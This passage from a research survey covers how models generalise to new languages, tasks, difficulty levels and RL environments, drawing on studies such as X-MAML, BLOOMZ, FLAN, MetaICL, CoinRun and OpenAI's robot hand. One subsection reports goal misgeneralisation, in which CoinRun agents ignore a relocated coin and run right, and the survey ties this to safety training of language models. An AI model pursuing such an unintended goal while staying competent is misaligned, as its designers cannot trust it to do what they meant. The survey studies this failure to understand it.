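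Later work started from models pretrained on many languages. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer with Meta Learning*, Nooralahzadeh, Bjerva and colleagues (2020) trained multilingual BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned the model on 433,000 English sentence pairs, applied MAML to 2,500 pairs in one further language, and tested it on the remaining languages in a set of 15. They call the method X-MAML.

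Accuracy averaged 65.3% after training on English alone, 67.3% after adding the best further language for each test language, and 69.0% after adding the best two. But the best languages were chosen by their test accuracy, and each test language had 91 possible pairs. Averaged over all choices of one further language, accuracy was 66.3%. Adding Swahili lowered accuracy in 12 of the other 14 languages. Machine-translating the English training data into each test language gave an average of 71.6%, higher than any version of X-MAML.

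The baseline model, which scored 65.3%, was also not trained on the 2,500 extra pairs. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did try ordinary training on those pairs, and report that meta-learning was clearly better. They also found a smaller benefit in answering questions about a passage, where the average score rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

In both projects, the inner step and the outer objective used the same language, so the model was trained to learn a language from little data but not to transfer from one language to another. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to train for this transfer directly in *Learn to cross-lingual transfer with meta graph learning across heterogeneous languages*. A survey by Li, Lee and Vu (2022), *Meta Learning for Natural Language Processing*, classes their work as domain generalisation with languages as domains, so the outer objective uses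 a different language from the inner step, as in MLDG.

### A comparison on equal terms

Kang, Coavoux and colleagues (2024), in *Should Cross-Lingual AMR Parsing go Meta?*, compared meta-learning with pooled training under conditions as similar as they could make them. The task was to turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning. The graph for a sentence about a dog eating a bone, for example, has nodes for the dog, the bone and the act of eating. They took about 55,000 English sentences with their graphs and machine-translated the sentences into 13 other languages. They then trained one model on all 14 languages with MAML and another on the same data pooled, and tested both on *The Little Prince* in French, Chinese, Korean, Farsi and Croatian.

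Without any examples in the test language, MAML averaged 48.5 and pooled training 48.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning on 32 examples in the test language, MAML scored 47.3 and pooled training 48.3. After 128 examples, both scored 48.5. MAML is designed for learning from a few examples, but 32 of them lowered its score by 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 for pooled training. The fine-tuning examples came from sources such as web forums and news, while the test was a novel, and this second shift, in genre, may have caused the drop. Kang and colleagues say they didn't tune the pooled model's learning rate, which may have favoured MAML.

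The 2018 and 2024 systems differed in several ways, and no experiment shows which differences explain why meta-learning helped only in 2018. Gu's translation system started without pretraining, so it had to learn nearly everything from the 18 practice languages. Kang's model had been pretrained on many languages, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it already handled the five test languages well enough. They also point out that their 14 training sets were translations of the same sentences. A model trained on the pooled sets can learn from that overlap without a special objective. Li, Lee and Vu offer a more general explanation for poor results with learned starting weights. They say these methods are so sensitive to hyperparameters, and even to random seeds, that they need exhaustive tuning.

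Pretraining at scale can also produce some of the ability that meta-learning was meant to provide. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) notes that GPT-3, when given one example translation in its input, translated from several languages into English almost as well as the best systems of the time. These languages included Romanian, one of Gu's test languages. GPT-3 had no meta-learning objective, but its training data contained some Romanian.

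### Fine-tuning on instructions in many languages

The largest of these experiments uses pooled training only. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two families of pretrained models on many tasks at once, with each task written as an instruction. They fine-tuned BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters, pretrained on 46 human languages) to produce BLOOMZ, and mT5 (up to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 101 languages) to produce mT0. They then tested the models on kinds of task absent from fine-tuning, such as choosing the more plausible ending of a story.

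One version of BLOOMZ was fine-tuned on tasks in English only. It still improved on tasks in other languages, by more than 50% over plain BLOOM in choosing how a text continues. All of these languages were in BLOOM's pretraining data, so this is very close to the fine-tuning experiment that a reader of Bergman's draft suggested. Fine-tuning in all 46 languages worked even better, including on English tasks. But the multilingual collection also contained more kinds of task, so the extra languages may not explain all of the additional improvement.

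Sutawika and colleagues also tested languages that nobody had meant to include in either stage, and accuracy on the task of comparing two sentences rose in all of them. But when they searched BLOOM's pretraining data, they found small amounts of these languages. Thai made up about 0.006% of the 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 20 million tokens, enough to fill dozens of novels. So the result shows that a model needs little text in a language to apply its skills there, but not whether it could do so without any.

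Part of the improvement may have little to do with Thai. Plain BLOOM scored close to chance on these tests, which the experimenters attribute to their simple, untuned instructions. A model that learns from English tasks to follow an instruction and choose one of the permitted answers will score higher in every language it can read at all.

The reader had predicted that the held-out language would improve but lag behind the others, and that the lag would be smaller in larger models. The held-out language clearly improved, but the lag is harder to establish. BLOOMZ did better in English, French and Spanish than in languages with less pretraining text, but the fine-tuning data had almost the same mix of languages as the pretraining data, so either stage could be the cause. Every language improved as models grew from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Sutawika and colleagues describe a gap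 that widened with size, but it is between models with and without fine-tuning, not between languages. Testing whether the lag shrinks in larger models would require fine-tuning models of several sizes with and without Hindi and comparing their results in Hindi.

BLOOMZ was fine-tuned on material in 46 languages, but the instructions were always in English. On the sentence-comparison task, it scored 53.0% with English instructions and 40.4% when people had translated the instructions into the language of the material. (Guessing would score 33%.) Another version, trained partly on machine-translated instructions, scored 49.0% with English instructions and 43.9% with the human-translated ones. Varying the language of the material had therefore not fully prepared BLOOMZ for a change in the language of the instructions. This task was the worst case. On three other tasks, machine-translated instructions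 lowered BLOOMZ's scores by less than three points.

### From easy material to hard

Most of the fine-tuning tasks for BLOOMZ had short answers, often a single sentence or less, so long answers were a new kind of shift. Any step from simple to advanced writing is likely to involve longer answers too. BLOOMZ wrote programs with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM, the model before fine-tuning, and its first-attempt success rate on a standard set of programming problems was 12.1%, down from 15.5%. On a translation task, preventing BLOOMZ from stopping early raised its BLEU score by nine points. On that task, at least, the model could still write longer answers and had only learned from the easy material to stop too soon.

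Results are better when researchers vary difficulty on purpose. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained language models easy examples and tested them on hard ones. They defined hardness in seven ways, six based on human standards, such as a question's grade level, and one based on a model's loss. They tried three simple training methods: putting examples in the input, training a small classifier on the model's internal features, and fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

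Models trained on easy data often did fairly well on hard data, and in some cases did as well as models trained on hard data. Hase and colleagues conclude that collecting easy data can be better even for someone who cares only about hard problems, because hard data cost more and contain more mistakes. The mistakes also complicate the comparison, because a model trained on hard data is easier to match if, say, a third of the answers in its training set are wrong.

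Nobody scored these models on hard examples during training, so they had no practice at getting from easy to hard. If ordinary training already closes most of the gap, a reward for closing it can add little. The probable reason is again pretraining. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has already been trained on university physics and legal judgments, so only its fine-tuning lacked hard material. Easy examples may be enough to show such a model what the task is. This reasoning would not apply to a model pretrained on nothing beyond grade-school texts.

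*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) comes closer to Bergman's idea of a reward for performance on hard material. It trains an evaluator on easy tasks, which people can judge reliably. The evaluator then scores a model's attempts at harder tasks, and the trainers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or to reward the model in further training. This method needs no human judgements of the hard tasks, whereas the reward in Bergman's scheme depends on real advanced text.

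### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments rewards a model for generalising from simple to advanced material in many languages and then tests it on advanced material in a new one. The translation and parsing studies vary the language but not the difficulty, and the easy-to-hard studies don't train models across languages. BLOOMZ was trained on many languages and tasks, but its training didn't reward transfer.

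A direct test would have to train a model from scratch, because any large collection of web text contains advanced Hindi. It would need simple and advanced writing in about thirty languages, and only simple writing in a few test languages. The training data would have to be searched thoroughly for advanced text in the test languages, since BLOOM's Thai shows that even tiny percentages matter. Simple and advanced texts should cover the same topics, or the model might only learn that advanced writing is more often about politics. But the advanced Hindi must not be a translation of French passages in the training data, since the model could then draw on their content.

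At least six versions of the model would be needed to tell the possible explanations apart. All of them train on the simple Hindi.

| Version | Advanced text in the other languages | Advanced Hindi in training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple only | none | no |
| Pooled | merged with the simple text | no |
| One score | gives a single reward per language | no |
| Gradient | serves as the outer objective after an inner step on simple text in the same language | no |
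| Mismatched | as above, but the inner step uses simple text in a different language | no |
| Ceiling | merged with the simple text | yes |

The comparison between the gradient and pooled versions matters most. Both use the same advanced text, so comparing them addresses the reader's question about whether the scheme was just training on the harder task. If the mismatched version does as well as the gradient version, practice at the step from simple to advanced within a language wasn't what helped. The one-score version is closest to what Bergman wrote, and would show how much worse the results are without the gradient. Either of the two could also keep a separate set of parameters for the outer objective, as he wanted.

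A useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that a version achieves on advanced Hindi:

$$\frac{L_{\text{simple only}} - L_{\text{version}}}{L_{\text{simple only}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per character. Suppose the loss is 1.50 for the simple-only version, 1.30 for pooled training, 1.25 for the gradient version and 1.00 for the ceiling. Pooled training then closes 40% of the gap and the gradient version 50%, so rewarding transfer is responsible for ten points, and most of the benefit comes from the advanced text itself. The experimenters should also compute the measure separately for words that don't occur in the simple Hindi, since a large loss on those words could hide real progress on sentence structure.

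The test set should include several languages, some without close relatives in training, because Hindi alone would be too small a sample. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Romanian gained most from related languages, and X-MAML's results changed with the choice of a single language. Tuning hyperparameters requires separate validation languages. The choice of these matters too, since Gu and colleagues got better results on Finnish when they validated on Romanian, and on Turkish when they validated on Latvian. Repeating the experiment with 3, 10 and 30 training languages, while keeping the total amount of text constant, would show whether adding languages helps in itself.

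Advanced Hindi would be a new domain, but the shift from easy to hard material would be familiar. To test a new kind of shift, the experimenters could use one of Bergman's other examples and train the same models further on Hindi fiction, then test them on Hindi non-fiction of the same difficulty. All the earlier text would have to be of one genre. A model that had only learned how advanced writing differs from simple writing would have no advantage on this test over a model trained on pooled data.

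## Held-out tasks in language models

Languages and hospitals are domains of a single task, such as translation or diagnosis, but with language models, researchers can treat whole tasks as domains. If they write every task as an instruction ("Translate this sentence into French", "Is this review positive or negative?"), following instructions is the single task and each dataset is a domain. *Instruction tuning* means fine-tuning a pretrained model on many such datasets. BLOOMZ is a multilingual example. Instruction tuning is pooled training, because the held-out tasks are used only for the final test.

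### Holding out whole types of task

A new dataset is an easy test for a model that has trained on others of the same type. For example, a model trained on film reviews should find restaurant reviews easy to judge. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) therefore sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and, for each type, tested a model that had not trained on any of it. They also excluded types that were too similar, so the model they tested on *entailment* (deciding whether one sentence implies another) had not trained on detecting paraphrases either. The tuned models, called FLAN, started from a base model with 137 billion parameters.

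In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single model, T0, and held out four types of task: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, telling apart the senses of a word, and choosing how a passage continues. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built the largest collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which has 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types and removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. Otherwise, a model could have trained on writing questions about a passage and then been tested on answering questions about the same passage. This left 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks in English.

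All three projects reported large gains on the held-out types. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in either model's prompt, although this count uses the instruction that scored best on each dataset's validation data. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Wang, Mishra and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0. The same model scored 30.2 before instruction tuning, and copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5. A model fine-tuned directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

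### Learning a task, or learning what is wanted

These gains may reflect skills the models already had. When asked to translate French into English, FLAN's base model scored 7.2 BLEU with no sample translations in its input and 34.7 with five. After instruction tuning that included no translation, FLAN scored 35.5 with no samples. The base model could evidently translate already, and the tuning mostly taught it to do so on request.

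Results on entailment were mixed. On one difficult dataset, where guessing would score 33.3%, FLAN scored 47.7% without examples, while the base model scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five. On an easier dataset, FLAN scored 43.0% without examples, below the base model's 54.7% with five.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on the same data without instructions. This model averaged 37.3 on four held-out task types, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Replacing each instruction with the dataset's name gave 46.6. Training on many tasks therefore helped much less when the training data didn't include instructions.

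Instructions could lower scores when the test already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or passage. T0 scored 33.65% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions.

The type of task varied throughout these models' training, so a held-out type is a new domain but a familiar kind of shift. *Super-NaturalInstructions* also tests a new kind of shift, a change in how the prompt describes the task. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on prompts with a definition of the task, two worked examples, or both, and tested each model on every form of prompt.

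| Prompts in training | Test: definition | Test: two examples | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Two models trained on the same 757 tasks, one from prompts with only examples and the other from prompts with only definitions. When tested on prompts with definitions, the first scored half as high as the second, so training on a variety of tasks did not prepare it for a new way of describing them. A model trained on prompts with both did nearly as well with either as the model trained on that type alone.

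### More tasks, more examples and larger models

Training on more tasks improved results on held-out tasks in all three projects. Wei and colleagues tuned models on one to seven types of task and tested them on three others. Each added type raised the average score except sentiment analysis, which added very little, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at seven. With all seven types in training, using four datasets per type instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. T0's accuracy on five test datasets rose from 39 to 49 and then to 55 as Sanh and colleagues added training datasets.

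The added tasks in these experiments differed in kind from the earlier ones, so the effect of number alone is hard to isolate. Wang, Mishra and colleagues instead drew their training tasks at random, and found that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Their three-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and about 54 with all 757, a gain of roughly 2.3 points per doubling. If the larger Tk-Instruct improved at that rate, it would need about 40 times as many tasks, or some 30,000, to match the model trained directly on the test tasks.

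Adding examples beyond 64 per task didn't help. This agrees with the bounds of Gouk and colleagues, in which more examples per domain generally can't replace more domains.

The findings on model size conflict. Instruction tuning made versions of FLAN with eight billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, and helped only those with 68 and 137 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. But T0 improved with only three billion parameters, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0 may have done better because its base model had first learned to fill in missing words, which may be better preparation than only predicting the next word, or because its instructions were more varied. They also found that writing more instructions per dataset improved results, whereas Wei and colleagues found almost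 no effect. Since the two projects differed in both pretraining and instructions, the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

### Practice at learning from examples

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, replaced pooled training with explicit meta-learning. Each training sequence contains $k = 16$ examples of one task with their answers, followed by another input $x_{k+1}$ whose answer the model has to predict. The objective is

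$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})\big].$$

The inner step is in-context learning from the 16 examples, and the outer objective is the error on the last example in the sequence. With no in-context examples ($k = 0$), this becomes pooled training. All the examples in a sequence come from the same task, so training teaches the model to learn a task rather than to transfer from one task to another.

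They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) and divided 142 datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways. Four of these divisions held out a whole type of task. They also tried a reversed version, in which the model learns to predict the input from the answer, then picks the answer that makes the input most likely. The table shows scores averaged over the seven divisions, using a mixture of accuracy and a related measure.

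| Task training | Examples in the test input | Ordinary version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| None | 16 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| Pooled | 0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| MetaICL | 16 | 41.6 | 49.1 |

MetaICL beats pooled training by 4.1 points in the ordinary version and 10.2 in the reversed one, but the pooled model received no examples of the new task. Compared with a model that received the same 16 examples but had no extra training on tasks, MetaICL gains 4.4 and 5.9 points, some of which could come from the extra training rather than the meta-learning objective. A pooled model with 16 examples in its input would be a better baseline for measuring what that objective adds.

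The gains also varied a lot between held-out types. In the reversed version, training on other tasks raised the score on entailment from 39.9 to 54.6, but raised the score on question answering only from 40.8 to 41.9. In the ordinary version without examples, pooled training lowered scores on question answering and paraphrase detection when these types were held out.

Min and colleagues then kept the number of training datasets at 13 and changed only their variety. One set covered many types of task, including question answering, entailment and topic classification, while the other was limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech. MetaICL scored 45.6 after training on the varied set and 38.8 after the narrow one, while pooled training scored 35.2 and 29.9 respectively. Training on the full collection of 61 datasets gave MetaICL 43.3 on the same test tasks, slightly less than the varied 13,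 but in the reversed version the full collection was better by 1.9 points. When they drew training sets of the same size at random, scores also depended considerably on which tasks were included.

### Practice on unseen databases

Unlike MetaICL, the algorithm in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2020) needs no labelled examples of the new task. It is nearly a direct copy of MLDG. The model has to turn a question such as "How many farms are in each city?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Each database is a domain with its own tables and columns, and the model receives their names along with the question. The algorithm takes its trial step on some training databases, then measures the model's errors on others.

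The table shows the percentage of correct queries on new databases, averaged over three runs. The middle column is for a faster version that ignores second derivatives.

| Test | Pooled training | Faster version | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 55.6 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| English questions, no word matching | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| Chinese questions about English databases | 29.7 | 32.5 | 34.3 |

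The full algorithm's gains are larger than the margins of error, which are about one point. They are largest where the model can't rely on a hand-written rule that matches words in the question to column names. Practice with unseen databases therefore partly replaced knowledge that engineers would otherwise build in. In a further test, the trained model's internal features also made it easier to identify which columns a question was about, which supports this conclusion. The parser still gained 1.9 points in English and 2.6 in Chinese on the final test sets when it used BERT, a pretrained language model, as its first stage.

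This is one of the better results for rewarding held-out performance, but it closes only a small part of the gap between familiar and new databases. In a separate experiment, pooled training reached 78.2% on questions about familiar databases, about 22 points above its accuracy on new ones. The algorithm also improved accuracy on familiar databases by 1.1 points, so some of its benefit may be ordinary protection against overfitting. The method may have worked here because the parser was trained on hundreds of databases, whereas image benchmarks often provide three to five domains. However, Fish failed on photographs from hundreds of camera locations. MLDG's early gains on images were about as large as the parser's, and they disappeared when other researchers retested it with equal tuning.

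### From mathematics to other fields

Developers now put much of their effort after pretraining into mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and hope the model will also get better at other tasks. They can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones.

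*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when the rules or appearance of a task change after training. One task is finding a route through streets using pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with both changes, while models that only had supervised fine-tuning seemed to memorise the rules they had trained on. Changed rules are a new kind of shift, though a small one, for a model trained on a single set of rules. But the reinforcement learning started from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which was needed to stabilise the format of their answers. The result therefore supports using reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, not instead of it.

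Supervised fine-tuning may lose generality because it penalises every departure from the written solution, including harmless differences in wording. But the data may matter as much as the algorithm. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the supervised fine-tuning data to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning in models that process images and text. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model's solutions than after reinforcement learning.

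Transfer between whole fields is less dependable. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) takes more than 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that do well in mathematics and tests them on two groups of tasks. The first needs other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and the second needs little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. An index measures how much of a model's improvement in mathematics carries over to each group of tasks. Some models transferred their improvement and others did not. This is compatible with the success on changed rules, because a model can handle a variation on its training task without improving in another field. The comparison can't show by itself why only some models transferred their improvement, because such models also differ in size, pretraining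 and training data.

In these comparisons, transfer is a by-product of training on a narrow range of tasks, and the objective does not reward it. To test whether training on more fields improves transfer, experimenters would have to train copies of one model on one, two, four and eight fields, with the same total number of problems and amount of computation, and test them all on other fields. *MetaICL* includes a small version of this experiment, which compares training on 13 varied datasets with training on 13 similar ones.

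### Whether an unseen task is really unseen

Researchers who hold out a task usually remove it only from fine-tuning, so it may still appear in the pretraining data. Sanh and colleagues point to websites of trivia questions with answers, which are exactly what one would use to train a model to answer questions from memory. They suspect that such material explains much of language models' ability to do tasks without examples.

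The test questions may also be on the web. Wei and colleagues searched their pretraining data for sequences of about 13 words that also occurred in test examples, and scored FLAN on the examples without overlap. Many datasets overlapped substantially, but FLAN generally did no worse on the clean examples. In two entailment datasets, nearly every example overlapped. In over 97% of those cases, the shared text was in the passage, which came from Wikipedia, and not in the statement the model had to judge. These results suggest that FLAN wasn't relying on copied answers, but the check can't detect paraphrases or translations, or show whether the pretraining data contained other examples of the same type of task.

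Outsiders can't run even this check if a developer keeps the pretraining data secret. Wang, Mishra and colleagues could not tell whether InstructGPT, an OpenAI model they compared with their own, had trained on their test tasks. Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold its data. Testing the same model before and after training in mathematics removes some of the uncertainty, since both versions had the same pretraining. However, apparent transfer to other fields may only mean that the mathematics training made memorised answers easier to retrieve, much as instruction tuning let FLAN use its existing ability to translate.

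One remedy is to use tasks written after the pretraining data were collected. The model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have trained on similar tasks. If a model has trained on decades of mathematics competitions, solving a problem from this year's competition is little evidence that it can handle distribution shift. The problem also stops being held out for any later model whose training data include it.

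Synthetic tasks give experimenters more control. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on regression tasks they had generated, so they knew exactly which tasks were new to the model. Researchers can rarely afford to train a large language model this way, but they can test an existing one on a familiar puzzle with altered rules, as *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* does. Memorisation then lowers the score, because the usual answer is often wrong. The alterations should be arbitrary and drawn at random, because a popular variant of a puzzle may also be on the web.

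## Held-out environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that chooses actions in an *environment* and learns from the rewards it gets. If an agent starts with random weights and learns only inside a simulator, and another program generates the environments from random numbers, experimenters know exactly which environments the agent has met. By contrast, it is hard to prove that a task is new to a model pretrained on the web. Experimenters can also train one agent on a hundred environments and another on a hundred thousand, whereas MLDG's cart-pole test had nine pole lengths. And they can draw training and test environments from exactly the same distribution, as the guarantees of Baxter and of Gouk and colleagues require.

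Experimenters can also control whether a new environment differs in its starting position, in how it responds to actions or in what it rewards. Each of these differences adds to the mismatch term in Liu's bound for reinforcement learning.

### Unseen levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. The coin is the only reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for the same number of steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Another agent trained on a new level every episode, about two million in all. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

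| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 CoinRun levels, both networks learned those levels almost perfectly but failed on a third of the new ones. The larger network's performance gap between training and new levels fell from 12.9 points with 1,000 training levels to 1.8 with about 4,000, and almost closed with 16,000. In the worst-case bounds of Gouk and colleagues, four times as many domains would only halve the corresponding error term, so CoinRun levels evidently have a lot in common.

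The number of levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the squares around it, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and took about 128,000 to close. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and larger networks again generalised better.

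They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The new domains in all of these tests differ from the training domains in the layout of their levels, which also varied throughout training. Even so, agents needed thousands of training levels to generalise to new ones. Thirty languages or three picture styles are very few training domains by comparison, although a pretrained model doesn't have to learn everything from them.

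### Not knowing how the new level works

Cobbe and colleagues made CoinRun agents behave more randomly in training, either by replacing some of their actions with random ones or by rewarding them for varying their actions. Both methods improved results on new levels more than penalising large weights or training on altered copies of the screen did.

Dibya Ghosh and colleagues proposed a theory in 2021 that could explain this. A finite set of training levels leaves open how a new level works, because several possibilities fit everything the agent has learned. The agent is therefore uncertain which environment it is in, so it is in effect acting on incomplete information even if the screen shows the whole level. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of such problems.

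They illustrate the problem with a game in which the agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows until it gets the answer right. After enough training, the agent knows every training picture and never needs a second guess, so it has no reason to learn what to do after a wrong one. Suppose a new picture then looks 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog. An agent that always gives its best guess will never finish if the picture shows a dog. An agent that switches after a mistake needs 1.4 guesses on average. An agent without memory can't tell that it has already guessed wrong. It can partly make up for this by choosing at random each time, but even with the best proportions it needs 1.98 guesses on average.

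Training on more levels helps because the agent cannot memorise them all, so it sometimes fails in training and has to learn to recover. This is also a reason to give agents a memory and train them to use it, much as ARM and ICRM learn to use inputs from a new domain.

### A coin that is always in the same place

Adding more levels can't fix every failure. In every CoinRun level, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs to the right earn the same reward. Two million levels therefore provide no more evidence than one about which behaviour the designers intended. The coin's position corresponds to feature 3 in the example with three features and two training domains.

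Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested the consequences in 2021 by moving the coin to random places after training. Their agents still avoided obstacles well, but generally ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it was in their way. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's skills carry over to the new environment, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In some ways this is a worse failure than falling into the first pit, because the agent remains competent.

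When the experimenters placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. A rough calculation shows why so few levels could be enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those. The agent loses only 1% of its reward, but over two million levels it fails 20,000 times, which gives it plenty to learn from.

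This remedy requires the designers to know what to vary. Cobbe and colleagues had also made a version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over platforms, where running right isn't enough, but only to measure overfitting in another game. In a more complicated environment, the designers may not notice that two goals always earn the same reward. Safety training of language models has the same problem.

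### From a simulated hand to a real one

A robot trained in simulation has to work in a world that the simulation gets slightly wrong. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by training the robot in many simulations that are wrong in different ways, in the hope that reality will be another variation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used it to train a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software computed which faces of the cube to turn, so the agent only had to learn the physical movements.

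They randomised friction, gravity, the size and mass of the cube, delays between command and movement, and noise in the sensors. For the separate network that located the cube in camera images, they varied lighting, camera positions, colours and textures. Without randomisation, that network's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

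Choosing the ranges manually is laborious, so an algorithm sets them automatically. Each quantity $\lambda_i$, such as gravity, varies uniformly between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. For the robot hand's movements, both limits start at the value measured on the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick one quantity at random and set it to one of its two limits.
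2. Draw all the other quantities from their current ranges.
3. Run the agent in the resulting simulation and record how well it does.
4. Once there are enough results for that limit, move it outwards if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one.

By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams. Agents that trained on these wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly than those that started with narrow ones.

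Akkaya and colleagues compared the methods on the simpler task of turning a block to a required position, up to 50 times in a row. The simulated test used the ranges that people had chosen, and the real test had ten trials per agent.

| Training ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 15 hours | 21.0 | 1.4 |
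| Automatic, after 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two agents that trained for 14 days did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did about five times as well on the real hand. They differed only in their training environments, so the wider ranges are the likely cause. The longest run also used more computation, so its lead is harder to interpret. Hand-chosen ranges had worked better in an earlier project, with 18.8 successes, but the hardware and the simulation had changed since then and nobody retuned the ranges.

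The Rubik's cube was much harder. Solving a well-scrambled cube took 43 successful movements, and the best agent averaged 26.8. It completed the sequence in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors to track its faces. It never completed the sequence when the cameras had to track the faces as well.

The experimenters then disturbed the real hand in ways they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The agent still managed several turns under every condition, but they didn't measure how much its performance fell. The glove partly changes friction, which had varied in training. Tied fingers are closer to a new kind of shift.

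Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of a similar disturbance in simulation by disabling a random joint of the hand partway through each of 10,000 trials. The agent dropped the cube more often at first, then gradually less often, though it never did as well as with a working hand. Broken joints are not among the randomisations they list, so this is some evidence of adaptation to a new kind of shift.

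Several results suggest that the agent used its network's memory to work out how its current environment behaved. It took about 4 seconds to flip the cube in later attempts, 1.6 seconds less than in its first, and it slowed down again when the experimenters erased its memory. After the agent had handled the cube for a few seconds, the experimenters could also tell from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. The agent had not been trained to record the cube's size, but knowing it was useful because the agent was rewarded for moving the cube in an environment that was different every time.

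### Games assembled from parts

Procgen varies the levels of a game, and the robot project varied the physics of a single task. DeepMind's XLand varies the goal as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated each task from a three-dimensional landscape, a goal for each player, and other agents to play with or against. A goal combines simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something, as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". Hide and seek needs only one relation, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

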